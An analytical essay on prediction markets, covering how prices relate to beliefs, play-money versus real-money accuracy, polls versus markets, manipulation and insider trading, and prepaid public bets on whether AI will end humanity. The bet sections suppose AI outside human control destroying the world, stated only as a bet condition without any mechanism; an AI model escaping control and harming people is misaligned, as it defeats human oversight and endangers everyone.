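The investor and the campaigner would pay different prices for the same contract even though they agree on the probability. A prediction market brings together thousands of people like them, with different motives and beliefs, and newspapers report the trading price as the chance of the event. Researchers can compare these prices with what happened, and ask whether the forecasts would have been worse if the traders had used play money or simply stated a probability. Most of this research is about accuracy, and we can learn little from it about honesty, because a market price isn't any one person's statement.

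### How a contract gets its price

A typical contract, like the one in the accident example, pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a buyer pays 45 cents, the seller in effect puts up the other 55, and the winner takes the whole dollar. If some traders learn something that makes the event seem more likely, they buy, and the price rises until buyers and sellers balance again.

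In September 2004, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at about 70% of its payout on the Irish exchange TradeSports. Most observers took this to mean that he had a 70% chance of winning. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), this interpretation exasperated the economist Charles Manski, who thought nobody had shown why a price should equal a probability.

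Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed a simple case in which traders care only about expected money and each has a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. At a price of 70 cents, everyone who puts the chance above 70% spends their whole budget buying, and everyone who puts it lower spends theirs selling. Buyers put up 70 cents of each dollar paid out and sellers put up the other 30, so the two sides balance only if 70% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 70%.

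The average belief could still be far from 70%. If 70% of traders put Bush's chance at 71% and the rest are sure he will lose, the average is just under 50%. If instead 70% are sure he will win and the rest put his chance at 69%, the average is about 91%. In general, a price of *π* is compatible with any average belief between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*².

In Manski's model, prices also tend to be too close to 50 cents. Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, with an average of 20%. The price settles where it equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it, at about 29 cents. This resembles the favourite–longshot bias at racetracks, where outsiders win less often than their odds imply and favourites win more often. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali used the same equation to explain that bias in 1977.

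Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people stake everything they have on a small advantage. They assumed instead that traders value money by its logarithm, which implies a moderate dislike of risk. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximises

*q* ln(*y* + *x*(1 − *π*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*y* − *xπ*),

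and the solution is

*x* = *y*(*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*)).

Traders buy in proportion to the gap between their belief *q* and the price *π*, and sell if the gap is negative. Since purchases must equal sales, the sum of *y*(*q* − *π*) across all traders must be zero, where *y* is a trader's wealth. The price therefore equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price in the last example would be 20 cents instead of 29.

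With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but usually by no more than about a percentage point when beliefs lie within ten points of one another. The difference grows when beliefs are more spread out or the price is close to zero or $1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model the worst case and have some evidence that real markets do better. On the eve of the 2004 election, Bush's contract cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. If traders' beliefs were like the public's, these figures imply an average belief of between 54% and 59%, depending on the other assumptions. But this is an easy test, because the theory predicts close agreement when prices are near 50 cents.

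A market price can be useful without matching the traders' average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's argument something of a red herring, since he did not show that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. That is a good defence of prices as forecasts, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the traders believe, because the price also depends on how much money each of them has and how they feel about risk.

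### A football season with and without money

In 2003, the Pentagon dropped a plan for prediction markets on events in the Middle East after an outcry in Congress. In the debate that followed, the economist Justin Wolfers argued that such markets need real money to forecast well. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, challenged him to bet on it. The stakes were a bottle of Californian wine against a French one, Servan-Schreiber recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026).

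*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices on NewsFutures, a play-money exchange, with prices on TradeSports, a real-money exchange, for 208 American football games between September and December 2003. The researchers used the last price on each exchange before noon on game day. They also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people stated the probability that each team would win and were scored with a quadratic rule.

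| Measure | Average of contestants' forecasts | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Quadratic score in contest points (higher is better) | 9.32 | 12.41 | 12.43 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | −0.649 | −0.631 | −0.631 |

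None of the differences between the two markets was statistically significant. A large advantage for real money would probably have shown up, because the comparison was sensitive enough to show that NewsFutures was more accurate than the contestants' average, even though their absolute errors differed by only 0.007. NewsFutures finished the season sixth in the contest and TradeSports eighth.

Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors suggest two opposing effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information and to bet more when they are confident. But it gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as an inheritance. On NewsFutures, everyone started with a small allowance, and the only way to become rich was to make good predictions. Some successful traders accumulated up to 20,000 times that allowance, so their opinions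 had much more effect on prices.

The play-money traders on NewsFutures still had something to gain from accuracy, because the richest of them could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars each month. Unlike the TradeSports traders, they could not lose any of their own money.

Football may also suit play money unusually well. Newspapers analyse the teams every day and bookmakers publish their odds for free, so play-money traders may be able to use research done by people with real money at stake. The researchers acknowledge that large betting markets encourage research into football. They doubt that both exchanges just copied the bookmakers, because the two exchanges' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, but traders could still have started from published odds and adjusted them.

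### Other subjects and newer markets

In a similar comparison across a wider range of events, researchers found that real-money forecasts were significantly more accurate on subjects other than sports. This fits the idea that money matters more where fewer people publish good forecasts.

*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) studied iPredict, an exchange that offered both kinds of contract, which avoided some of the problems of comparing separate websites. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money appeared slightly more accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The overall result was misleading because the two kinds of contract covered different events, some of them harder to predict than others.

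Films provide less evidence. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) compares forecasts of box-office takings from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which use real money, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, which doesn't. The forecasts did not differ significantly, but the comparison covered only 19 films and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Servan-Schreiber now runs another play-money market, Hypermind, which specialises in politics and economics. Its best traders share yearly prizes of a few thousand euros. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports an average Brier score of 0.119 for its 1,141 completed markets. Samples from Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets, averaged 0.165 and 0.199, or 0.155 and 0.151 after he adjusted for the mix of subjects.

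The iPredict results show why this comparison is weak evidence that play money is better. The three companies mostly asked different questions in different years, and adjusting for broad categories such as "economy" doesn't make the questions equally hard. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three are probably about equally accurate, which is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in the answer.

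He also compared calibration, or how closely prices match the frequency of events. If a market is perfectly calibrated, 30% of the outcomes priced at 30 cents happen. The average error was 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Good calibration doesn't by itself show that a market can predict individual events, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the next toss. About 88% of the Kalshi markets in this comparison were priced between 45 and 50 cents, many of them short-term contracts with roughly even odds.

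An analysis by Asterisk (2026) examined whether more trading makes Kalshi and Polymarket more accurate. The author discarded the sports, cryptocurrency and other markets he considered useless, which left 6,797. Among these, higher trading volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He also wanted to compare the two companies with Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, where people state probabilities without trading, but too few of their questions overlapped. He notes that the operators of the large markets have not shown that their forecasts are more accurate than those from older methods. He used to work for Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he isn't neutral.

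### Trading against stating a probability

Most comparisons of markets with polls have the same problem as comparisons between websites, because markets and polls draw different people. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, found that the Las Vegas betting market for football was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts, and 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters.

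A better comparison came from a series of forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to predict political events around the world. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project randomly assigned over 2,400 of them to either a market or a prediction poll. People in the poll stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores, while traders in the market were ranked by earnings.

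Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls became more accurate than the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the combined probability. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. In Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, said that in theory markets should always win.

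The best polls in this comparison with a market did more than ask people for their forecasts. They let people discuss the questions in groups of up to 15, then used a statistical formula to give some opinions more weight than others. A market also gives successful forecasters more influence by making them richer, so a simple average, which counts everyone equally, was at a disadvantage against it.

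Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed another difference by having the same people trade and state their beliefs. In the tournament's third season, the project assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal. Before each order, traders had to state how likely they thought the event was. The researchers then compared the market's prices with forecasts made by combining the stated beliefs in different ways. Their Brier scores count the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice what they would be on the scale used in the Hypermind comparison.

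| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, moved further from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the final belief forecast | 0.210 |

The final belief forecast scored slightly better than the price, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average of the two scored significantly better than the price alone and improved the forecast on 85% of the questions. The stated beliefs therefore contained some information that the price did not reflect.

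The last adjustment, which researchers call extremizing, makes a combined forecast more confident. If several people each say 70% for partly different reasons, all their reasons together may justify a higher figure. The formula replaced a combined probability *p* with

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

which turns 70% into about 84%. The adjustment is much more drastic for rare events, turning 1% into about 0.01%. The researchers chose its strength using earlier forecasts of ordinary political events, so there is no reason to trust it for disasters with no precedent.

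An obvious objection to these experiments is that the markets used play money. Dana's traders received a $250 gift card for taking part in at least 25 questions, however well they did. They also competed for a place on the leaderboard and the chance to join an elite group. The risk of losing real money might have made them research the questions more thoroughly or kept less informed traders out. Dana and colleagues reply that other markets have done well without financial incentives. The football results support them, but the iPredict results suggest that Dana's market might have been more accurate with real money.

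The traders could also see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so their answers included some of the information already reflected in that price and might have been less accurate without a market. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the comparison with team polls, because the poll forecasters were separate from the market traders.

Dana's experiment also offers rare evidence on whether traders act on the beliefs they state. About 16% of orders contradicted the trader's own estimate. For example, someone might pay $65 for a contract with a $100 payout after saying that the event was 45% likely. Such orders were more common when people were closing an existing bet (28%) than when they were opening a new one (13%), so some may have accepted a worse price to secure a profit. Most of the other orders fitted the stated beliefs, although traders were not paid for honest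 answers. It is less clear whether people would be as open when a truthful answer could embarrass them or help a rival.

### Who is forecasting

Who makes the forecasts seems to matter more than whether they trade or answer polls. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of "superforecasters", selected from the top 2% of earlier participants, with groups of other participants about three times as large in the tournament's last season. The superforecasters were more accurate in both markets and polls, and the difference between markets and polls was too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters selected for their trading did just as well in a later poll as those selected for their stated probabilities.

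The market in this comparison used an automated trader that Robin Hanson had designed for markets with few participants. It always offers to buy or sell, and changes its price after each trade. If someone's purchases move the price from *p* to *q*, their profit is proportional to ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and to ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. This is the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new price and the old one. A person who trades only once and wants the highest expected profit should therefore move the price to the probability they believe, just as they would report that probability under a proper scoring rule. Trading and answering a scored question are therefore almost the same task, which may help to explain why the two methods did equally well.

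In a separate experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that this automated design was more accurate than an ordinary market in which people trade only with one another. The advantage was largest on questions with little trading. An ordinary market can't use what someone knows if nobody will take the other side of the bet.

### Predicting central banks

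Interest-rate decisions are a convenient test for today's prediction markets because they happen on schedule and have clear results. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project, sells superforecasters' predictions. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by its data scientist Karvetski, compared those predictions with Polymarket's prices for 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast covered three outcomes: a rise, a cut or no change.

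The superforecasters had the better Brier score on 76% of days, and their daily average was 0.135, compared with 0.159 for Polymarket. When each meeting counted equally, the averages were 0.102 and 0.126. The 1,756 daily forecasts are repeated predictions of only 25 decisions, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. A few surprising decisions could have produced much of the difference.

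Aaron Brown re-examined the data in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. He calculated that someone who bought contracts the superforecasters considered underpriced and sold those they considered overpriced would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets. But the best forecast was a mixture of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket. Because he chose these weights after seeing the results, the mixture was bound to do at least as well as either forecast alone. Still, the result is consistent with Dana's finding that prices and stated probabilities each contain information that the other lacks.

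Kalshi has also done well on interest rates. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper which found that the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely matched every Federal Reserve decision from 2022 to June 2025. This is a fairly easy test, since the Federal Reserve usually signals its decisions in advance, and the test gives a market the same credit for putting the right outcome at 55% as at 99%. Brown reports a more informative comparison with other forecasts, in which Kalshi was about as accurate as a New York Fed survey and Bloomberg's consensus of economists, and more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus on consumer prices.

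Competing forecasters also learn from the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest rates about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters did better by ignoring the market when it overreacted. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low nineties. They were right, but this is weak evidence of skill. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, the quadratic penalty for a 92% forecast would have been only 0.0064, whereas a wrong forecast of 100% would have received the maximum penalty.

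### Manipulation and insider trading

A large stake can attract people who want to change the price or the outcome instead of predicting it. Suppose a political campaign buys contracts on its own candidate to make him look like the favourite. In theory, better-informed traders can then profit by selling until the price falls back. Dana and colleagues cite experimental work from 2006 by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, and say that attempts to manipulate prices usually fail and can even make them more informative.

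This correction depends on other traders noticing the mistake and having enough money to bet against it. A writer in Asterisk found that, among the markets he considered useful, the median had about $42,000 of trading. A campaign could afford to distort a market of that size, at least for a day or two, and a news report might quote the price before anyone corrected it.

More trading doesn't solve the problem if someone can change how the contract pays out. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around large prediction markets. If a contract depends on the reading of a particular thermometer, a trader can win by heating the thermometer. Other traders who suspect this will bid the price up, and the price may then be right about the reading but misleading about the weather. If a contract depends on a news report, traders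 have a similar reason to pressure the reporter.

Insider trading is different, because it can make prices more accurate. Servan-Schreiber also mentions suspicions that people traded on secret knowledge of military operations. A soldier who bets on a raid he knows about is backing a sincere and well-founded belief, and his purchases move the price toward the truth, though they may also warn the enemy. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, they will trade less or demand better prices, so the market will get less information from them. The worst case is an insider who can cause the event, since he has a reason to bet on it and then make it happen.

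Servan-Schreiber claims that play-money markets and polls are immune to this sort of fraud. They are certainly safer, since nobody is likely to tamper with a weather station for a share of Hypermind's few thousand euros. But someone who wants to influence headlines doesn't care about the prize. If accounts are free, as they were on NewsFutures, that person could open many and use the play money in each to push the price in the same direction.

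### Long waits and small probabilities

A bet on a distant event ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within *T* years, and the interest rate is *r*. The exchange holds both sides' money until then without paying interest. A trader who cares only about expected money and puts the probability at *p* will buy only if the price is below

*p* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ,

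and will sell only if it is above

1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)ᵀ.

Between these two prices, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank. The table shows this range for a trader who thinks the event has a 1% chance, at an interest rate of 4%.

| Time until the contract ends | Buys only below | Sells only above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 cent | 2.0 cents |
| 1 year | 0.96 cents | 4.8 cents |
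| 5 years | 0.82 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 20 years | 0.46 cents | 54.8 cents |

A five-year contract could therefore trade at 15 cents even if most people thought the event had a 1% chance, because none of them would find it worthwhile to sell. A few enthusiasts who thought it more likely could hold the price there by trading with one another. The range is so lopsided because a buyer ties up only a few cents, while a seller has to put up most of a dollar. If the exchange paid 4% interest on the money it held, the range would shrink to 1 cent. Traders can sell their position early, but only to someone else who is willing to wait.

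Dana and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, which found that the favourite–longshot bias grows with the time left until a contract ends. In Dana and colleagues' own data, prices were also less accurate relative to stated beliefs when the answer was further away. Their estimates imply that in a market with almost no gap between buying and selling prices, the price was the better forecast in the last three months and the weighted beliefs were better before that.

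Tied-up money doesn't seem to explain that result, however. If it did, the early prices should have been badly calibrated compared with the beliefs, but the beliefs did better early on mainly because they more clearly separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The traders were also using play money, which they couldn't have put in a bank, though they could have used it for quicker bets.

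Small probabilities are hard to infer from prices, even without a long wait. In Manski's model, a price of 1 cent is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 0.01% and 1.99%. That range is narrow in percentage points, and Manski describes prices near zero as very informative about average beliefs, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. If traders' beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 2%, the price in his model would be 1.96 cents, almost twice the average belief and close to the highest.

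Traders who dislike risk would bring the price closer to the average, so this probably overstates the problem in real markets. The evidence on actual prices is mixed. Brown found that outcomes Polymarket gave less than a 20% chance almost never happened at the central-bank meetings, as the favourite–longshot bias would predict. The same was true of the superforecasters' estimates. He also says the research on Kalshi found it particularly good at measuring the risk of extreme economic results.

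Overall calibration figures don't show how accurate forecasts of unlikely events are, because an average error of 2 percentage points is minor for an event with a 40% chance but as large as the whole estimate for one with a 2% chance. To tell whether contracts priced at 1 cent pay off 1% of the time or 2%, a researcher would need the results of roughly 400 independent contracts at that price. A single bad miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. In December 2021, shortly before the Omicron variant spread, Kalshi's traders gave only a 3% chance that weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany would pass a certain level. Cases did pass it, but about one in 33 events given a 3% chance should happen even if the forecasts are well calibrated.

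## Prepaid bets on the end of the world

A trader who bets on human extinction can never collect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would make such a bet. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if everyone dies before 2030. If humanity survives, the buyer loses 10 cents, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Someone certain of extinction therefore has no more reason to buy the contract than someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

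Someone who bets on the end of the world can't use the winnings if it happens, so the usual remedy is to prepay the bet. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe.

### Paying the pessimist first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, proposed a prepaid bet on the end of the world in a 2007 blog post. In his example, a pessimist expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and an optimist expects this in 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, then the pessimist pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the pessimist has received ten ounces and owes nothing. If this happens in 2030, the optimist finishes ten ounces ahead.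 Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would produce an estimated date for the apocalypse, by which he meant any event that made money useless, including the arrival of a benevolent superintelligence.

Robin Hanson objected in the comments that such bets would just reproduce interest rates. People pay interest partly because they want things sooner and partly because they may never have to repay, and Hanson saw no easy way to separate the two. Yudkowsky replied that people thinking about superintelligence might settle on a different rate from the bond market. He also felt uneasy about taking a bank's money expecting never to repay it, whereas both sides of a bet would understand what they were doing. But he later added a note to his post accepting that Hanson had shown why the idea wouldn't work. Another reader noted that ordinary ageing and death would affect the rate more than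 the apocalypse would, since an old man who doesn't care about his heirs also gains by taking money now and owing it later.

The economist Garett Jones, blogging for Econlib (2012), suggested much the same contract. He called it an "uninsurance" policy because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought someone who expected American government bonds to become worthless within 12 years could take $1 now and promise $2 later with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. Those promises amount to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. The extra six points cover counterparty risk, the chance that the other side of a bet does not pay. Jones considered this risk the real obstacle.

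His readers replied that people can already make this kind of bet by taking on long-term debt. A homeowner who takes out a mortgage gets the money now and can keep living in the house until the world ends. One reader therefore found it odd that survivalists aren't deep in debt.

*Betting on bad futures*, an online discussion of Jones's idea, goes further into the problem of trust. Alice believes that the world will end in a year, so she plans to spend everything she has by then. Bob can foresee this and won't lend to her. Collateral would protect Bob, but Alice could sell it and spend the proceeds instead of borrowing. A house is an exception, because she can pledge it and still live in it. If the world doesn't end, she could also repay Bob out of later earnings, provided she still has a job and doesn't declare bankruptcy.

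### Three bets

At least three people have since made such bets in public, on similar terms. The repayments in the table are adjusted for inflation, and the last column shows the yearly interest rate at which an ordinary loan would cost the same.

| Pessimist and optimist | Paid at the start | Repaid if humanity survives | Length | Equivalent real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 after 1 January 2030 | 13 years | 5.5% |
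| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 after 1 January 2030 | Under 4 years | At least 19% |

Caplan (2017) published the terms of the first bet in Yudkowsky's own words. Yudkowsky wins only if AI outside human control ends the world, and the world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. If someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, Caplan wins. Caplan says he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200.

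The second bet was a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost confidence in work on existential risk and wanted more money for animal welfare, looked for someone very worried about AI. He found Greg Colbourn, who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Grilo was leaning toward The Humane League, an animal charity.

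Colbourn had also tried and failed to interest Caplan in a bet in 2024. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces that he has now accepted the terms Yudkowsky got. He considers this a much better deal for himself because he will double his money in under four years instead of almost 13. He adds that worried people should also prefer the new bet, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

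### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives $1 and must repay $*k* after *T* years if humanity survives, and let *p* be the probability that he gives to its ending before then. He would also rather have money now than later even if he were sure to live. Let *r* be the real interest rate at which he makes that trade, so that $1 today is worth as much to him as (1 + *r*)ᵀ dollars in *T* years. If he spends the dollar at once, he has had the use of it whatever happens, and the expected repayment is (1 − *p*)*k*. The bet is worth taking when

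(1 + *r*)ᵀ > (1 − *p*)*k*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ/*k*.

The table shows the break-even probability for each bet, assuming that the one from 2026 lasts three and a half years.

| Bet | *r* = 2% | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35% | 6% | Any probability will do |
| 2024 | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| 2026 | 46% | 41% | 30% |

In the 2017 bet, the break-even probability depends almost entirely on the real interest rate, *r*, because small differences in interest compound over 13 years. At 5.5%, the break-even probability is zero. Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. An observer can learn more from the shorter bets, although a pessimist who took one for the money could still put the probability of doom anywhere from about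 30% upward.

The optimist's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of belief. Grilo assumed that shares would earn him 5% a year after inflation, which turns €10,000 into about €12,000 by January 2028. To match that, he needed to expect only 60% of the €20,000 on average. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone by then should also have accepted Grilo's side, if they trusted Colbourn to pay. Grilo assumed in his calculation that he would receive 90% of the money on average, and that 10% allowance for things going wrong is over 250,000 times the risk of extinction that he was betting against.

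This allowance also prevents bets with people who are only moderately worried. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at 5% and, like Grilo, values money at 5% a year. For €10,000 now, she should agree to repay at most about €12,600. An optimist who thinks extinction is impossible but allows 10% for default would want at least €13,300, so no terms will suit them both. With that allowance, a deal is possible only if the pessimist puts the chance of extinction above 10%.

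Larger multiples would test stronger claims. On the 2024 timetable, someone who says that doom is 90% likely should be willing to repay up to €120,000 for €10,000. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post claimed to have made a bet with a multiple of 100 in 2008. He said that he paid Yudkowsky $10, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligence that didn't share human values and the world survived. Ignoring interest, someone who accepts this bet for the money must think that outcome has less than a 1% chance. But they could think so because they expect that nobody will ever build a superintelligence.

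### The same money from a lender

The break-even formula compares taking the bet with doing nothing. But a pessimist may also be able to take out a loan, which, like the bet, would not be repaid if the world ended. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the only difference was that two prominent people had publicly recorded their predictions.

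The algebra supports him. If the pessimist borrows $1 at a real interest rate of *i*, the expected repayment is (1 − *p*)(1 + *i*)ᵀ. With the bet, it is (1 − *p*)*k*. The factor 1 − *p* cancels, so the bet is cheaper only when (1 + *i*)ᵀ is greater than *k*, whatever the probability of doom. On the terms of the 2024 bet, anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 21% should prefer the loan.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this argument in the discussion under Grilo's post. He thought Colbourn could do better by his own standards if he borrowed €10,000, gave it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn answered that banks had refused him a mortgage, regardless of his assets, because his only income was a small, irregular amount of rent. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%.

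Repaying a €10,000 loan in January 2028 would cost about €14,200 at 10% interest and €16,700 at 15%, compared with €20,000 plus inflation for the bet. The loan is cheaper at either rate, but lenders of this kind require cryptocurrency worth more than the loan and may sell it if its price falls. Grilo required no collateral, which may have been worth several thousand euros to someone who couldn't get an unsecured loan elsewhere.

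Yudkowsky had a different objection, which commenters in the same discussion repeat. Suppose Colbourn sets aside €20,000 to make sure he can pay in 2028. He has then locked up €20,000 to have €10,000 to spend now. If the world ends, the €20,000 goes unused, and if it doesn't, he hands it over and is €10,000 worse off. He could instead spend €10,000 of his own money and keep the rest. The bet helps a pessimist only if he doesn't set the repayment aside, which is what worries the optimist.

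A pessimist can escape this by repaying out of future earnings, and one suggestion is to allow an extra year after the deadline to earn the money. Colbourn instead hoped that his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, would more than double if humanity survived, so that he could repay Grilo and still make a profit. But an investor who thought AI harmless and expected cryptocurrency to triple would have the same reason to take the €10,000. Used this way, a prepaid doom bet is a loan for buying risky assets, and a pessimist's willingness to accept it is evidence of his view of those assets.

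### Reasons other than the odds

Yudkowsky warned in a comment under the announcement that his 2017 bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent a strong view of the odds. If he had bet for the money, and discounted future money at 2% a year, the bet would imply that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that the program AlphaGo would not win its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky explained that he made the new bet because he thought it would be amusing to put Caplan's winning streak behind the survival of humanity. He did add that surviving until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask of the streak.

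Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. According to Grilo, the estimate was slightly lower, so Colbourn expected to lose a little money without any interest. Colbourn said his main motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He would count the bet as a success if the attention it drew persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He also thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028.

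Even a bet made for publicity gives some evidence of what the bettor believes. A person who puts doom at 50% expects to repay €10,000 on average, while one who secretly puts it at 1% expects to repay €19,800. Bluffing therefore costs about twice as much, and Alex Tabarrok's argument for betting in general is that it makes bluffing expensive. But the comparison assumes that both people value the initial €10,000 equally. In the break-even formula, (1 + *r*)ᵀ is the number of later euros that one euro now is worth to the pessimist. If he believes that the next two years will decide how governments regulate AI, he may value a euro for campaigning now at three or four later ones. The bet is then worth taking however unlikely he thinks extinction by 2028 is. Colbourn's bet is therefore good evidence that he considered the matter urgent, but weak evidence that he assigned any particular probability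 to extinction.

Several people in the discussion disliked this mixing of motives. One thought it slightly harmful to present a money-losing bet as a statement of belief when the bettor hopes publicity for his cause will make up for the loss. When someone praised the two men for showing conviction, another replied, "No beliefs make this rational for Greg." That goes too far, because a pessimist who can't get an unsecured loan and wants to spend the money immediately can gain from the bet at the odds Colbourn gave. The first complaint is more reasonable. If campaigners often pay for attention this way, other people's bets become harder to interpret.

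Optimists can also have reasons to bet or not to bet that are unrelated to their beliefs about extinction. Caplan enjoys betting and has built part of his reputation on it, so another public wager is worth something to him apart from any payout. Colbourn had offered on X for nearly a year to take up to $250,000 and repay double after five years, a return of about 15% a year for anyone who ruled out doom. One person accepted, for about $30. Many optimists had probably never seen the offer, and those who had might not have trusted a stranger on the internet with their money, so the low uptake is weak evidence that they secretly feared extinction.

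After the bet with Grilo became public, more people offered to take Grilo's side, some for six-figure sums. The difficulty now was guaranteeing payment. Colbourn was willing to pledge a house he owned, but had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that such a contract would not be enforceable. Another commenter thought a court might treat the bet as a mortgage at an illegally high interest rate. Colbourn's wish to do good with the money reassured Grilo, because it suggested that Colbourn would also keep his word. Someone else in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion, writing that if the money might help save the world, a sincere pessimist would be crazy to hold some back for a debt. Colbourn replied that this kind of short-term thinking had created the danger.

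### Pensions, debts and sincerity

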